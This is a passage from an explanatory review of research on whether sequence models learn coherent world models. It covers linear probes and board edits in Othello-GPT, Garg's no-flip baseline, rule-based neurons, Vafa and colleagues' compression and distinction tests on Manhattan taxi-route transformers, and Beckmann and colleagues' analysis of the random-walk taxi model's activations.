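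Nanda and colleagues also simplified the edits by adding a multiple of the probe's vector for the desired state to the activations, instead of adjusting them repeatedly. This left an average of 0.10 errors after changing a disc's owner and 0.02 after erasing a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. Editing the linear board therefore changes the network's predictions at least as effectively as editing the nonlinear one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) obtained almost the same probe accuracies across eight layers, and reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

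### A baseline without flips

Most of a 75% probe accuracy comes from information that can be read directly from the move list, so it is less of a success than it may sound. A square is occupied if it belongs to the starting four or appears in the list, and the player who placed a disc often still owns it. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how well this information alone predicts the board.

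The strongest of Garg's baselines receives three facts about each square: whether anyone has played there, which player did, and how many moves ago. In effect, these facts describe the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. In the example at the start, they would list C4 as white's. A classifier trained on them can learn that old discs have often changed colour, but it cannot work out which ones did. It classified about 80% of squares correctly when the labels were black, white and empty, and about 81% when they were mine, theirs and empty. Much of this accuracy came from empty squares, and on occupied squares alone it was only about 65%.

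Garg calls the baseline's accuracy the floor. The ceiling is 1, because the moves fully determine the board, and the distance between them is the headroom. The share of headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe that only matches the baseline has a U of 0, and a perfect probe has a U of 1. The linear probe for black, white and empty was 74.5% accurate, which is below the baseline and gives a U of −0.30. The linear probe for mine, theirs and empty was 98.6% accurate, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. Since the baseline already includes everything about who placed which disc and when, this improvement reflects information about flips.

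The baseline used decision trees, which are more flexible than the linear first probe, so Garg repeated the comparison with linear classifiers throughout. Garg also tested how much the network's activations add to the baseline's three facts. The activations added 18 percentage points for mine, theirs and empty, but nothing (−0.1 points) for black, white and empty. A nonlinear probe for black, white and empty recovered 45% of the headroom, so the earlier nonlinear result is also evidence of flips, but weaker evidence than its high raw accuracy suggests.

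The baseline in this analysis controls for how much of the board one can work out by reading the moves and ignoring flips, whereas an untrained network controls for how much of the board survives a random transformation of the moves. A stronger baseline that guessed at flips, for instance from the number of neighbouring discs, would leave less headroom and could lower the 92%. However, Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the original experiments used, so the probes' accuracies are conservative. All of these results concern the network trained on random games. The floor also comes from random games, so one can't simply subtract it from the 90.6% accuracy of the nonlinear probe on the tournament network.

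Garg's evaluation also shows that the network does worse after a player passes. It predicted a legal move in 99.94% of 58,992 positions, but in only 98.67% of positions that followed a pass, an error rate more than 20 times higher. The move list doesn't mark passes, so the network has to infer from the board that a player had no legal move. After a pass, counting moves gives the wrong answer about whose turn it is, and every "mine" becomes "theirs".

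### A collection of local rules

Critics have questioned how the network produces this board. A person would replay the game and update the position after each move. An eight-layer transformer cannot do this for a 60-move game because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need as many layers as there are moves. The network must compute the board largely in parallel, and it may do so with a great many rules of thumb instead of one procedure.

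Researchers who reverse-engineered the network in 2024 concluded that it relies on many approximate rules. They counted 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, each a line of opposing discs with the player's own disc at the far end. About three quarters of these patterns belonged to a small group that a single neuron in the middle or later layers detected almost perfectly. The network's estimate of a square's state also rose and fell from layer to layer, as it would if approximate rules were overriding one another. The researchers thought it unlikely that a single compact algorithm operated alongside these rules, but could not rule it out.

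*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule in an early-layer neuron. The neuron responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the new disc may have trapped the discs below it. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs or whether the player had a disc at the other end, so other neurons have to correct it when it is wrong.

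Singh and colleagues automated the search for these rules. For each neuron they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activity from the board, the latest move and the discs that had just flipped. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained over 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 (counting from zero). These rules were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, while earlier layers seemed to build the board in a more distributed way.

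The researchers then replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Its performance dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead. This suggests that the trees capture most of what the neurons contribute.

A more targeted experiment gave weaker results. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose one pattern that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons that their trees associated with that pattern. In positions where only that pattern made the move legal, the move's probability fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and it fell to less than 1% of its original value in 5.8% of positions. Where only a different pattern made the move legal, the average drop was 3.1 points, and the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 1.5% of positions. The neurons thus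 have some of the specific effects that the trees predict, but the network usually has other ways to detect that a move is legal. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 also can't be accurately described by a short rule.

### Whether local rules add up to one board

These findings conflict with the idea of a world model only if a world model must be computed by a compact procedure. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg does not require this, because it does not specify how the earlier layers compute the state. A program that checks legal moves also runs as a long series of small local checks, even if its source code is short.

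Othello's rules have this local form. A move is legal if at least one of eight directions contains a line of opposing discs followed by one's own disc. A set of neurons can apply that rule directly and in parallel if each neuron detects a few such lines and any one of them is enough to raise the probability of the move. Many of the neurons that Singh and colleagues describe take the state of several squares as input, which is evidence that later layers use a representation of the board.

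There is also some evidence that the board has an internal structure. The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues use 192 separate vectors, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these vectors share parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each state, and a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix B. The score for state c on square s is

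score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c.

The same three state vectors therefore serve every square. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate vectors. Although the probe had no information about the board's geometry, its square vectors showed the order of the rows and columns. Edits based on the shared parts changed the predicted moves with nearly zero errors, even when the researchers altered several squares at once.

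However, the saving in parameters overstates the amount of shared structure. Only the differences between the three scores matter for each square, so the separate probes need just two vectors per square, or about 65,500 parameters in total. The factored probe saves around 14% of that. With 64 dimensions, one per square, the factored form could reproduce any set of separate vectors, so its success would not show any shared structure. The more informative results are that 52 dimensions are enough for the 64 squares and that the square vectors reflect the layout of the board.

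Editing the network's internal board can help distinguish the two readings. If all its legal-move predictions depend on one shared board, changing a square should alter every prediction that involves that square and no others. If the network instead has many separate routes from past moves to future ones, the edit should leave some of those predictions unchanged. The editing experiments mostly support a shared board, since the predictions after an edit contain about 0.1 errors per position on average.

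Late in the game, though, the network appears to predict some moves without relying fully on its board representation. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which a probe read all 64 squares correctly and the first at which the network ranked all the legal moves on top. From about move 30 onwards, the network sometimes ranked the moves correctly at an earlier layer than the probe could read the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal, a shortcut may be enough. Edits to the board representation still worked on 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to combine the board with shortcuts. In the terms of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the board representation strongly affects the output but may not be causally complete.

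Different move orders can produce the same board. None of these experiments shows whether the network then allows the same continuations after each order, which is what Vafa and colleagues' compression test measures. A probe can decode the same board after both orders even if the activations also retain information about the order, and that information affects later predictions.

They also do not establish whether the network has a general rule for flipping discs or a separate one for each line. Random data make this hard to determine because they cover the possible patterns so thoroughly. Twenty million games contain about 1.2 billion moves, and each move completes at least one of the 1,036 patterns, so an average pattern occurs more than a million times. With that many examples, a network can learn every pattern individually and still predict almost perfectly. A more decisive experiment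 would remove every game in which discs flip along one line, while keeping the squares on that line in use for other flips. A network with a general rule should handle the missing line when it first appears in a test, whereas a network with separate rules should fail only on that line.

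## Taxi routes in Manhattan: the case that the learned model is incoherent

Vafa and colleagues tested whether sequence models allow the same continuations after different histories that lead to the same state. They tested the two Othello networks and transformers that they trained to continue taxi rides through Manhattan. Their results are the best-known evidence that random training data produce better world models than goal-directed data, and also that random data are not enough. Nearly all the turns predicted by the transformer trained on random walks were legal, but it allowed different continuations about half the time after two different routes to the same intersection.

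### Three sets of rides

The researchers began with 15 million New York taxi rides from early 2014. They removed duplicates and rides outside Manhattan, which left 3.4 million, and matched each pickup and drop-off point to the nearest intersection on a street map. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, with each two-way street counted as two. Each street leaves its intersection in one of eight compass directions, and half of the intersections have at most two legal moves.

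Each training sequence gives the origin and destination, then the directions, then an end marker. The first dataset contains the shortest route for each taxi ride. The second contains the shortest routes on 50 altered versions of the map, in which the researchers lengthened every street by a random amount, as if traffic had slowed it down. Each street doubles in length on average, so the routes change only because some streets grow more than others. The third dataset doesn't use the taxi rides and consists of the random walks described earlier.

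For each dataset, the researchers trained a small and a large transformer and kept the one that predicted unseen rides better.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rides | 2.9 million | 30.6 million | 90.6 million |
| Tokens in the dataset | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Passes through the data | Until overfitting | 5 | 1 |
| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

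All three models did well on standard measures. They produced valid rides for 96% to 99% of origin-destination pairs that were not in the training data. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of pairs, and 94% of the noisy-path model's routes were the shortest on one of the 50 altered maps. The later failures surprised the researchers because reaching a destination by a short route seems to require a map.

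### Testing longer continuations

Different states can allow the same moves for a long time. In the Connect-4 variant with columns 1,000 discs high, all boards with fewer than 100 discs in every column allow the same sequences for the next 900 moves. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare the continuations that distinguish one state from another, however long they are.

Let L_W(q) be the set of legal continuations from state q, and L_m(s) the set of continuations the model accepts after history s. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a threshold ε, which the researchers set to 0.01. The true Myhill–Nerode boundary B_W(q₁, q₂) contains the continuations that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ only at their last move. The model's boundary B_m(s₁, s₂) contains the continuations that the model accepts after s₁ but rejects after s₂ only at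 their last move.

The distinction test takes histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to different states q₁ and q₂ and calculates two scores:

recall = |B_W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (L_m(s₁) \ L_m(s₂))| / |B_W(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |B_m(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L_W(q₁) \ L_W(q₂))| / |B_m(s₁, s₂)|

Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. On the eight-junction grid, the true boundary between junctions 2 and 3, up to a length of three moves, contains east-east, east-south-east and south-east-east. All three are legal from junction 2 and run off the grid from junction 3. A model that accepts all three after a ride to junction 2, but also accepts south-east-east after a ride to junction 3, misses one of the three differences, so its recall is 2/3. If it also accepts a move north after the ride to junction 2 only, its boundary contains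 east-east, east-south-east and north. The move north is illegal from both junctions, so the model's precision is also 2/3.

The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. There are no real differences to find, so the numerator of the precision formula is always zero. The researchers define precision as 1 if the model's boundary is also empty, so each pair either passes or fails, and the compression score is the average pass rate. Both tests are necessary; for example, the Connect-4 predictor that ignores the board passes every compression test, but its distinction recall is zero for any two boards.

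For the compression test on the taxi data, the researchers picked a random intersection and destination, then created two histories of equal length by walking randomly backwards from the intersection twice. They sampled 30 complete continuations from the model after the first history and checked the probability of every move in them after the second. If any move fell below the threshold, the pair counted as a failure. More samples could only uncover more failures, so the result is an upper bound on the true score.

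For the distinction test, they drew 1,000 pairs of different states. They computed the true boundary from all five-move continuations and estimated the model's boundary from 30 samples.

### Results on the taxi rides

| Model | Legal next moves | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
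| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The three trained models score about the same in the first two columns but differ clearly in the others. The random-walk model's recall of 1.00 means it reproduced essentially all the differences between pairs of intersections within five moves, which would be hard to do without accurate information about the streets near most intersections. Yet it failed half of the compression tests. When the researchers compared only the next move after each pair of histories, its compression score was 100%, so the disagreements appear later in the ride.

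The two models trained on goal-directed routes did poorly on both tests. The shortest-path model's compression score was lower at intersections with more two-way streets.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether these failures matter in practice. They let each model choose its route but replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, or detours, always leaving the destination reachable within 100 moves. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about a third of ordinary taxi routes would contain at least one. At that rate, the shortest-path model's success rate fell from 99% to 69%, so one detour was usually enough to make it fail. With a 10% chance of a detour, it completed 8% of rides and the noisy-path model completed 3%. With a 50% chance, neither completed any.

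The random-walk model still completed 97% of rides when half of the steps were random detours, and 74% when three quarters were. When the researchers always substituted the legal move that the model considered least likely, these figures fell to 93% and 51%. Judging by the standard errors, each condition had about 100 rides, so the figures are rough. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the hardest condition on 10,000 pairs of origin and destination, the model completed 64%. The random-walk model lost only two percentage points when half of its moves were random detours, so MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* overstates the result when it says that detours caused all the navigation models to fail.

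### A map drawn from the model's rides

The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's rides. They chose 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination, sampled one ride for each, and traced the rides on a map that had all the real intersections but no streets at first. Their program added the real street when a move was legal, and otherwise invented one in the stated direction, with the endpoint that let the ride continue as long as possible. No intersection could have more than four outgoing streets, and no invented street could be longer than half a mile. The program abandoned a ride if it could not add a street or if the ride ended in the wrong place.

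The resulting map for the random-walk model does not look much like Manhattan. Some streets labelled north-west lead east, and other streets would need flyovers to pass over the ones in between.

A model with a correct map might produce a similar tangle if it occasionally output a wrong direction. To test this, the researchers took valid rides and changed one direction at random in 20% of them, the same share of the model's rides that were invalid. The map reconstructed from these corrupted rides was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was not simply making transcription errors.

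The control supports that conclusion but does not rule out a correct map. Changing one direction leaves the rest of a valid route intact, so the program can often make the route fit by adding a single short false street. A driver with a perfect map who mistook one intersection for another would make a different kind of error. The driver's next directions would be right for the wrong intersection, and the program would have to invent streets to connect it to the correct one. Beckmann and colleagues later argued from the model's activations that its errors are the second kind.

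The drawing also exaggerates the errors. The program could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 rides, although only about 1,280 were invalid. So at least 700 valid rides must have failed because invented streets had taken places that real streets needed. Allowing eight streets per intersection and lengths of up to a mile reduced the failures to 1,323, but the map was still incoherent.

The random pairs of origin and destination were also harder than those in training. With pairs drawn as in training, more than 95% of each model's rides were valid, compared with 65% to 80% for random pairs. The researchers found false streets with both kinds of pairs. They acknowledge that a model's rides need not correspond to any fixed map. The drawings illustrate the errors vividly, but the compression and distinction scores are therefore better measurements.

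### The same tests on Othello

In Othello, training on random games nearly removed the problem. Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks from Li and colleagues' study. The network trained on random games had a compression score of 0.98 and a distinction recall of 1.00, while the one trained on tournament games scored 0.00 and 0.27 on the same measures.

In 98% of the tests, the random-game network accepted the same continuations after different move orders that produced the same board. Probes could not provide this evidence. The tournament network failed nearly all of the tests, even though probes can recover much of the board from its activations.

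The detour results were similar. The random-game network still completed 99% of games without an illegal move when the researchers replaced half of its moves with random legal ones. The tournament network's success rate fell from 100% to 66% when each move had a 1% chance of being replaced, and to 5% when the chance was 10%. At the 1% rate, about 45% of 60-move games would contain a detour, so most games with a detour failed.

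Vafa's explanation, as quoted by MIT, is that with two random players "you'd see the full set of possible moves", including bad ones that champions avoid. The results fit this argument for exploratory data, but they don't separate the effect of random play from the effect of more data, because the random-game network also trained on far more games.

The positions in the compression test also favoured the random-game network. The researchers found different routes to the same board by simulating 1,000 random games and keeping the boards that at least two games reached. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards must come from the opening. The network had trained on millions of such openings, but strong players would rarely reach them. The score of 0.98 is therefore good evidence that the network treats different routes to the same board as equivalent early in the game, but much weaker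 evidence that it does so in the middle of the game, where many more discs have changed colour several times.

### Differences other than randomness

The taxi comparison has a similar weakness. The random-walk dataset has 39 times as many tokens as the shortest-path dataset, and the random-walk model has about 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of randomness.

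The noisy-path model is a better comparison because it has the same size and architecture as the random-walk model. It processed about 8.4 billion tokens in five passes through 1.7 billion, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model. Neither model size nor the total amount of training can explain why the noisy-path model did so much worse. But the random-walk model saw 2.8 times as many distinct tokens, which could have helped.

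Comparing the two goal-directed models suggests that more data of the same kind would not have closed the gap. The noisy-path dataset is 14 times as large as the shortest-path dataset, and its model is much larger too, but distinction recall rose only from 0.20 to 0.24, and compression fell from 0.10 to 0.05. It would be surprising if 2.8 times as much data again raised recall to 1.00. This is an extrapolation, though, and a direct test would train the same network on equal amounts of each kind of data. It would also use the same starting points, because the taxi routes begin and end where passengers wanted to travel, while the random walks start at points spread evenly across the map.

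The tests also resemble the random walks more than the routes. They sample intersections and destinations evenly across the map and generate histories by random walks. A shortest-path model's training data contains almost nothing like these histories, so its training loss does not constrain its predictions after them. A model with a unified map would still predict correctly, because a new route to an intersection in the training data still ends at that intersection. The shortest-path model's failure therefore shows that it does not generalize to these histories, but does not show that it is unable to merge the kinds of histories it was trained on.

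A model that predicted the training data perfectly could still score poorly on some of these tests. After a history from the shortest-path data, it would accept only the rest of the shortest route, so its distinction recall would be low even if it had a flawless map. In the noisy-path data, the streets a driver has used are evidence about which of the 50 altered maps produced the route. A perfect predictor could therefore fail the compression test because it correctly makes different predictions after two histories that lead to the same intersection.

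Neither excuse applies to the random-walk model. A random walker's next move depends on the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far, and all three are the same for the two histories in each compression test. A perfect predictor would make the same predictions for both histories and pass every test at any threshold. The score of 0.50 is therefore the strongest evidence in the study that a sequence model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without treating equivalent histories alike.

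### How strict the compression test is

That score still depends on how Vafa and colleagues defined success. Suppose the model gives a legal turn a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after another. The two predictions are almost the same, but the pair fails because the threshold lies between them. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with other thresholds, using smaller samples.

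| Threshold | Compression, shortest paths | Compression, noisy paths | Compression, random walks | Distinction recall, random walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The random-walk model's compression score ranges from 0.16 to 0.99 depending on the threshold, so the claim that it fails half the time holds only for one threshold. At a threshold of one in a million, the model passes almost every compression test because it accepts nearly every move, including illegal ones, and its distinction recall drops sharply. At one in ten thousand, it does well on both tests but still fails about a fifth of the compression pairs.

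The researchers also tried accepting the smallest set of most likely moves whose combined probability exceeds 99.9%. The random-walk model then scored 0.73 on compression and 1.00 on both distinction measures. It doesn't completely pass both tests under any of these rules, but it does better overall than the other two models under all of them, so the evidence for that ranking is much firmer than the evidence for any particular score.

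The rule that a single violation fails a pair is also strict. If a continuation averages 50 moves, 30 continuations contain 1,500 predictions. A model that made independent errors on one prediction in 2,200 would fail about half of its pairs. To interpret a score of 0.50, we therefore need to know whether the errors are spread thinly across all pairs or concentrated in some of them.

The shortest-path model's failures appear to be concentrated in certain pairs. Its compression score was 0.14 with 10 sampled continuations and 0.10 with 30. If every continuation had the same independent chance of failing, tripling the number of samples would have reduced the score from 0.14 to about 0.003. Most pairs must therefore fail quickly, while a few pass nearly every time. Vafa and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the random-walk model, where it would matter more.

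Later work has not always kept the strict rule. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes compression precision as the fraction of continuations that pass, so scores under this definition are not comparable with scores under the original rule. If failures were independent, a model for which 97.7% of continuations passed would score 0.977 under the new definition but only 0.50 under the original.

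Insufficient training could also explain some of the failures. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that performance on the random walks does not level off within one pass through the data. They trained a narrower network with 48 layers for six passes. With ordinary next-token training, it scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of rides with random detours at 75% of steps, compared with 0.50 and 74% in the original study.

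Part of this improvement probably came from easier tests, because Teoh and colleagues used only origin-destination pairs at most 50 steps apart, whereas the original limit was 100. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original tests on both networks, the new network scored 0.523 on compression and the old one scored 0.524. The new network completed more rides with adversarial detours, 77.5% compared with 63.1%. Longer training, a different network shape, or both made the model more robust to detours, but did not make it better at merging histories, as measured by the compression test.

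### Good predictions from an incoherent model

Vafa and colleagues conclude that a sequence model can perform impressive tasks without recovering the world behind its data. None of the taxi models meets their definition of recovery. They think this matters because an incoherent model may fail when the task changes slightly, such as when a street is closed.

The paper also raises a concern about using sequence models in science. If a sequence model could recover the street map, people could map a city just by collecting directions from drivers. Researchers hope to learn from sequence models of proteins, genes and chemicals in a similar way. In those fields nobody has a complete map to check against, so accurate next-token predictions could give false confidence.

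The researchers found a similar gap in large language models of the time, which they asked to solve puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state in these puzzles is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the arrangement completely. Yet its compression score was only 0.21, because it often judged a further statement possible after one set of statements and impossible after an equivalent set. The eight models in the experiment scored between 0.08 and 0.53. The result supports the claim that a model can give good answers even when its states are inconsistent. But these models learned from general text, so the result is not evidence about random versus goal-directed data.

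Vafa and colleagues think random data help a great deal but do not guarantee coherence. The random-walk model saw many more kinds of route than the other two taxi models and did better on all their main measures, yet it still failed to reliably merge histories that lead to the same state. The random-game Othello network merged 98% of its test pairs at the same threshold. Since both networks learned from random legal moves, randomness alone cannot explain the difference. The Othello test mostly used openings that resemble the training games, while the taxi test drew the current intersection and the destination independently, which often places them much further apart than a random walk would.

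## The view that the map is faithful but unreliably used

The taxi network's internal workings may help explain why it often fails to merge histories. In a September 2026 preprint, Beckmann and colleagues analysed the activations of the random-walk taxi model released by Vafa and colleagues. They conclude that the model contains a faithful map of Manhattan and makes illegal moves when it fails to track the taxi's position on that map.

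### A direction for each intersection

The researchers ran the model on rides and recorded its activations at every intersection the taxi visited. For each intersection v, they averaged the activations over many visits to get c_v, then subtracted the overall average c̄:

u_v = c_v − c̄.

The result, u_v, is a direction in the model's 1,600-dimensional activation space. Destinations and earlier turns differ from visit to visit, so their effects largely average out, leaving what the visits have in common.

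To read the taxi's position on a new ride, the researchers picked the intersection whose average activations were closest to the current ones. At layer 18 of 48, this was correct for 99.7% of about 200,000 positions. Accuracy was also high at nearly every intersection. In a separate set of 6,000 rides, the method was correct on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of intersections, and on 77.8% of visits to the worst one.

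The directions also reflect the layout of the city. A linear function fitted on 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest almost perfectly (R² = 0.988), compared with an R² of about 0.5 for an untrained network. The researchers did not show that the model uses these coordinates.

### Moving the taxi inside the model

The researchers tested whether the model uses the encoded position by changing it, which they call a teleportation test. Suppose a taxi on the eight-junction grid is bound for junction 2, starts at junction 5 and goes north to junction 1. Its next move should be east. If an edit makes the model treat the taxi as being at junction 3, the model should choose west, even though that move is illegal at junction 1, the taxi's real position.

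The Manhattan version works in the same way. The taxi makes one move to an intersection X, which is one move from the goal. The researchers choose another intersection T, also one move from the goal but in a different direction, and change the activations h at layer 11 to

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X.

The test succeeds if the model's next move would reach the goal from T. In 200 trials it succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% with the directions of random intersections. Across all eligible situations, 94.0% of the 4,202 testable intersections passed in more than half of their trials, and 65.8% passed in every trial.

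This is good evidence that later layers use the position to choose a move. But in all these rides, only one move has been made and the goal is one move away, which is when tracking the position is easiest.

### Streets and a sense of direction

A map has to show where each street leads as well as list places. The researchers trained eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, to predict the intersection that a move would reach. They held out a quarter of the starting intersections so that the probes could not memorize the streets they were tested on. The probes identified the right intersection out of 4,516 candidates 89.2% of the time, including moves that the taxi did not make.

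A probe shows only that this information is readable. In a more causal test, the researchers inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which other intersection's direction grew the most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. But while a smaller model was being trained on random walks, its probe accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.6% and its top-five score on the causal test fell from 59.3% to 32.2%. The researchers attribute this disagreement to the artificial setup of the causal test, which gives the model only one past position, and they prefer the probe. Their explanation is plausible, but it leaves the evidence that these models use street connections weaker than the evidence that they use positions.

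The model also has what the researchers call a goal compass, a two-dimensional plane in its activations in which the angle encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed this plane, the share of rides that reached a goal 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves remained legal. The model therefore seems to handle whether a move is legal separately from whether it is useful.

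### How the model loses its place

The first cause of error is superposition, in which the directions that represent different intersections overlap. They have to overlap because the model represents more than 4,500 intersections, and 90% of the variation among their directions lies in 244 of its 1,600 dimensions.

The small grid shows why overlap is risky. Suppose a network represents the eight junctions as directions spaced 45 degrees apart on a circle. If it encodes the correct junction with a strength of 10, the two neighbouring directions each register 10 × cos 45°, or about 7.1, so the correct junction leads by 2.9. If the strength falls to 5, the lead shrinks to about 1.5, and half as much noise is enough to make a wrong junction the strongest. In the Manhattan model, the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, close to the angle in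 this example.

The position signal weakens when the goal is far away. When the researchers kept the moves of 800 rides fixed and replaced a nearby goal with a distant one, the signal weakened in 86.5% of cases. They don't know why, and the same moves are also a less likely route to the distant goal, so distance may not be the only cause.

The problem is worst late in a ride. The model calculates each position by combining the latest move with earlier positions. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, decoding accuracy fell from 99.8% to 14.8% when the researchers erased all the earlier positions, but only to 91.7% when they kept the last six. Errors in recent positions can therefore affect later ones.

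Training rides are rarely still far from their goal after many moves. In the stress test, which uses the random pairs of origin and destination from the original map drawings, the median distance to the goal is 32 moves, compared with 9 in ordinary rides like those in training. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the goal make up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in stress rides, but they account for 57.4% of the stress rides' illegal endings. An illegal ending is therefore about 24 times as likely per state there as elsewhere in the stress test.

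Finally, a wrong intersection becomes active, and the model makes a move that would be legal there. The researchers sorted 1,681 failures by what the activations showed just before the illegal move:

| State before the illegal move | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| An unrelated wrong intersection is strongest | 28.7% |
| A wrong intersection that overlaps with the true one is strongest | 24.7% |
| The true intersection is strongest, but another active one allows the move | 23.9% |
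| A signal to give up and stop the ride is active | 16.2% |
| The illegal move had a very low probability and was an unlucky draw | 6.0% |
| Unclassified | 0.5% |

The model had clearly lost track of its location in the first two groups, which make up 53% of the failures. The evidence is weaker for the third group, which requires only that one of the 12 or so most active wrong intersections allow the illegal move. A random intersection allowed it 32% of the time, so if these chances were independent, about 99% of random sets of 12 would meet the requirement. The single most active wrong intersection allowed the move in 55% of these cases. This is better evidence because it is well above chance, but it leaves many failures that one competing intersection cannot explain.

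The researchers could also cause such errors. In 400 healthy states late in rides, they strengthened a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. The model then made an illegal move in up to 48% of cases, and the move was always legal at the intersection they had strengthened. Random edits caused illegal moves in at most 12% of cases.

### Why many slips are harmless

Mistaking one intersection for another does no immediate harm if both allow the same moves, as intersections 2 and 3 do on the small grid. A network can therefore limit the damage from overlap by placing such intersections next to each other. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing, where an intersection's affordances are its legal moves.

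In the Manhattan model, the directions for intersections with the same legal moves tended to be close together. For 61.0% of intersections, the closest direction belonged to another intersection with the same set of legal moves. The most common set occurs at only 9.6% of intersections, so random placement would produce such a match less than 10% of the time. Legal moves also matched the clusters of directions much better than geographical location did.

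Packing protects only the next move. After that, the real and supposed positions may allow different moves, so the network has to recover quickly, using the earlier positions to help. In the stress test, the Manhattan model's strongest intersection was wrong at 1.52% of steps, and the model corrected 67.8% of these errors within five moves.

The grouping appears early in training. In a smaller model trained for 300,000 updates on random walks, the exact legal moves could be recovered for 99.4% of intersections after 10,000 updates. At that point, only 71.1% of positions could be decoded to the 90% standard, and more than half of the stress rides still contained an illegal move. By the end, 99.6% of intersections met that standard and 95.0% of stress rides were legal. Encoding the legal moves at each intersection was clearly not enough to keep rides legal. This is one training run, and other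 abilities improved at the same time, but the order fits the claim that finding the current position was the bottleneck.

### Reinforcing the correct position

If the map is sound and the position signal is weak, strengthening the signal should reduce the errors. The researchers therefore added the direction representing the true intersection to the activations at layer 11 after every move.

| Test | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement | Share of failures removed |
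|---|---|---|---|
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Rides completed with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The edit removed most of the illegal stress rides, which would be hard to explain if the model's knowledge of the streets were badly wrong. The other two results are weaker, since three quarters of the detour failures and two thirds of the compression failures remained. A better-tuned edit might fix more of them, because this one added the same amount at every step. But the compression result could overstate the benefit, because adding the same vector after both histories makes their activations more alike, whatever the vector represents.

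The position signal did not drop noticeably when the detour test forced a move on the model. Repeated forcing instead led the taxi into long rides far from the goal, where the signal was already weak. The test may therefore measure how well the model handles long rides more than how well it handles an unexpected turn.

A separate experiment explains more of the compression failures. The researchers took two 12-move routes to each of 60 intersections and changed only the destination. When the destination was 1 to 4 moves away, 98.3% of the pairs passed, compared with 100% at 5 to 11 moves and 16.7% at 61 or more. In 419 of the 420 combinations of route pair and distance, the position decoded from the model's activations was the correct shared intersection after both routes.

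The failures are concentrated in pairs with distant goals, where the test samples long continuations that give the model many chances to get lost. The original score of 0.50 is therefore weaker evidence that the model failed to recognize the current intersection. But this pattern doesn't prove that the model had fully merged the two histories, because its activations still contained the earlier positions on each route, and it used them later.

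The compression score can also overstate what a model has learned. After 200 training updates, the smaller model scored 0.404 on compression, although only 1.8% of its stress rides were legal. Its predictions agreed after different histories because they were wrong in similar ways.

### What changed with the training rides

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the models trained on goal-directed routes. These models did far worse on almost every measure except the compass, which the researchers tested by setting it to a chosen direction and measuring where the taxi went.

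| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections that pass most teleportation trials | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
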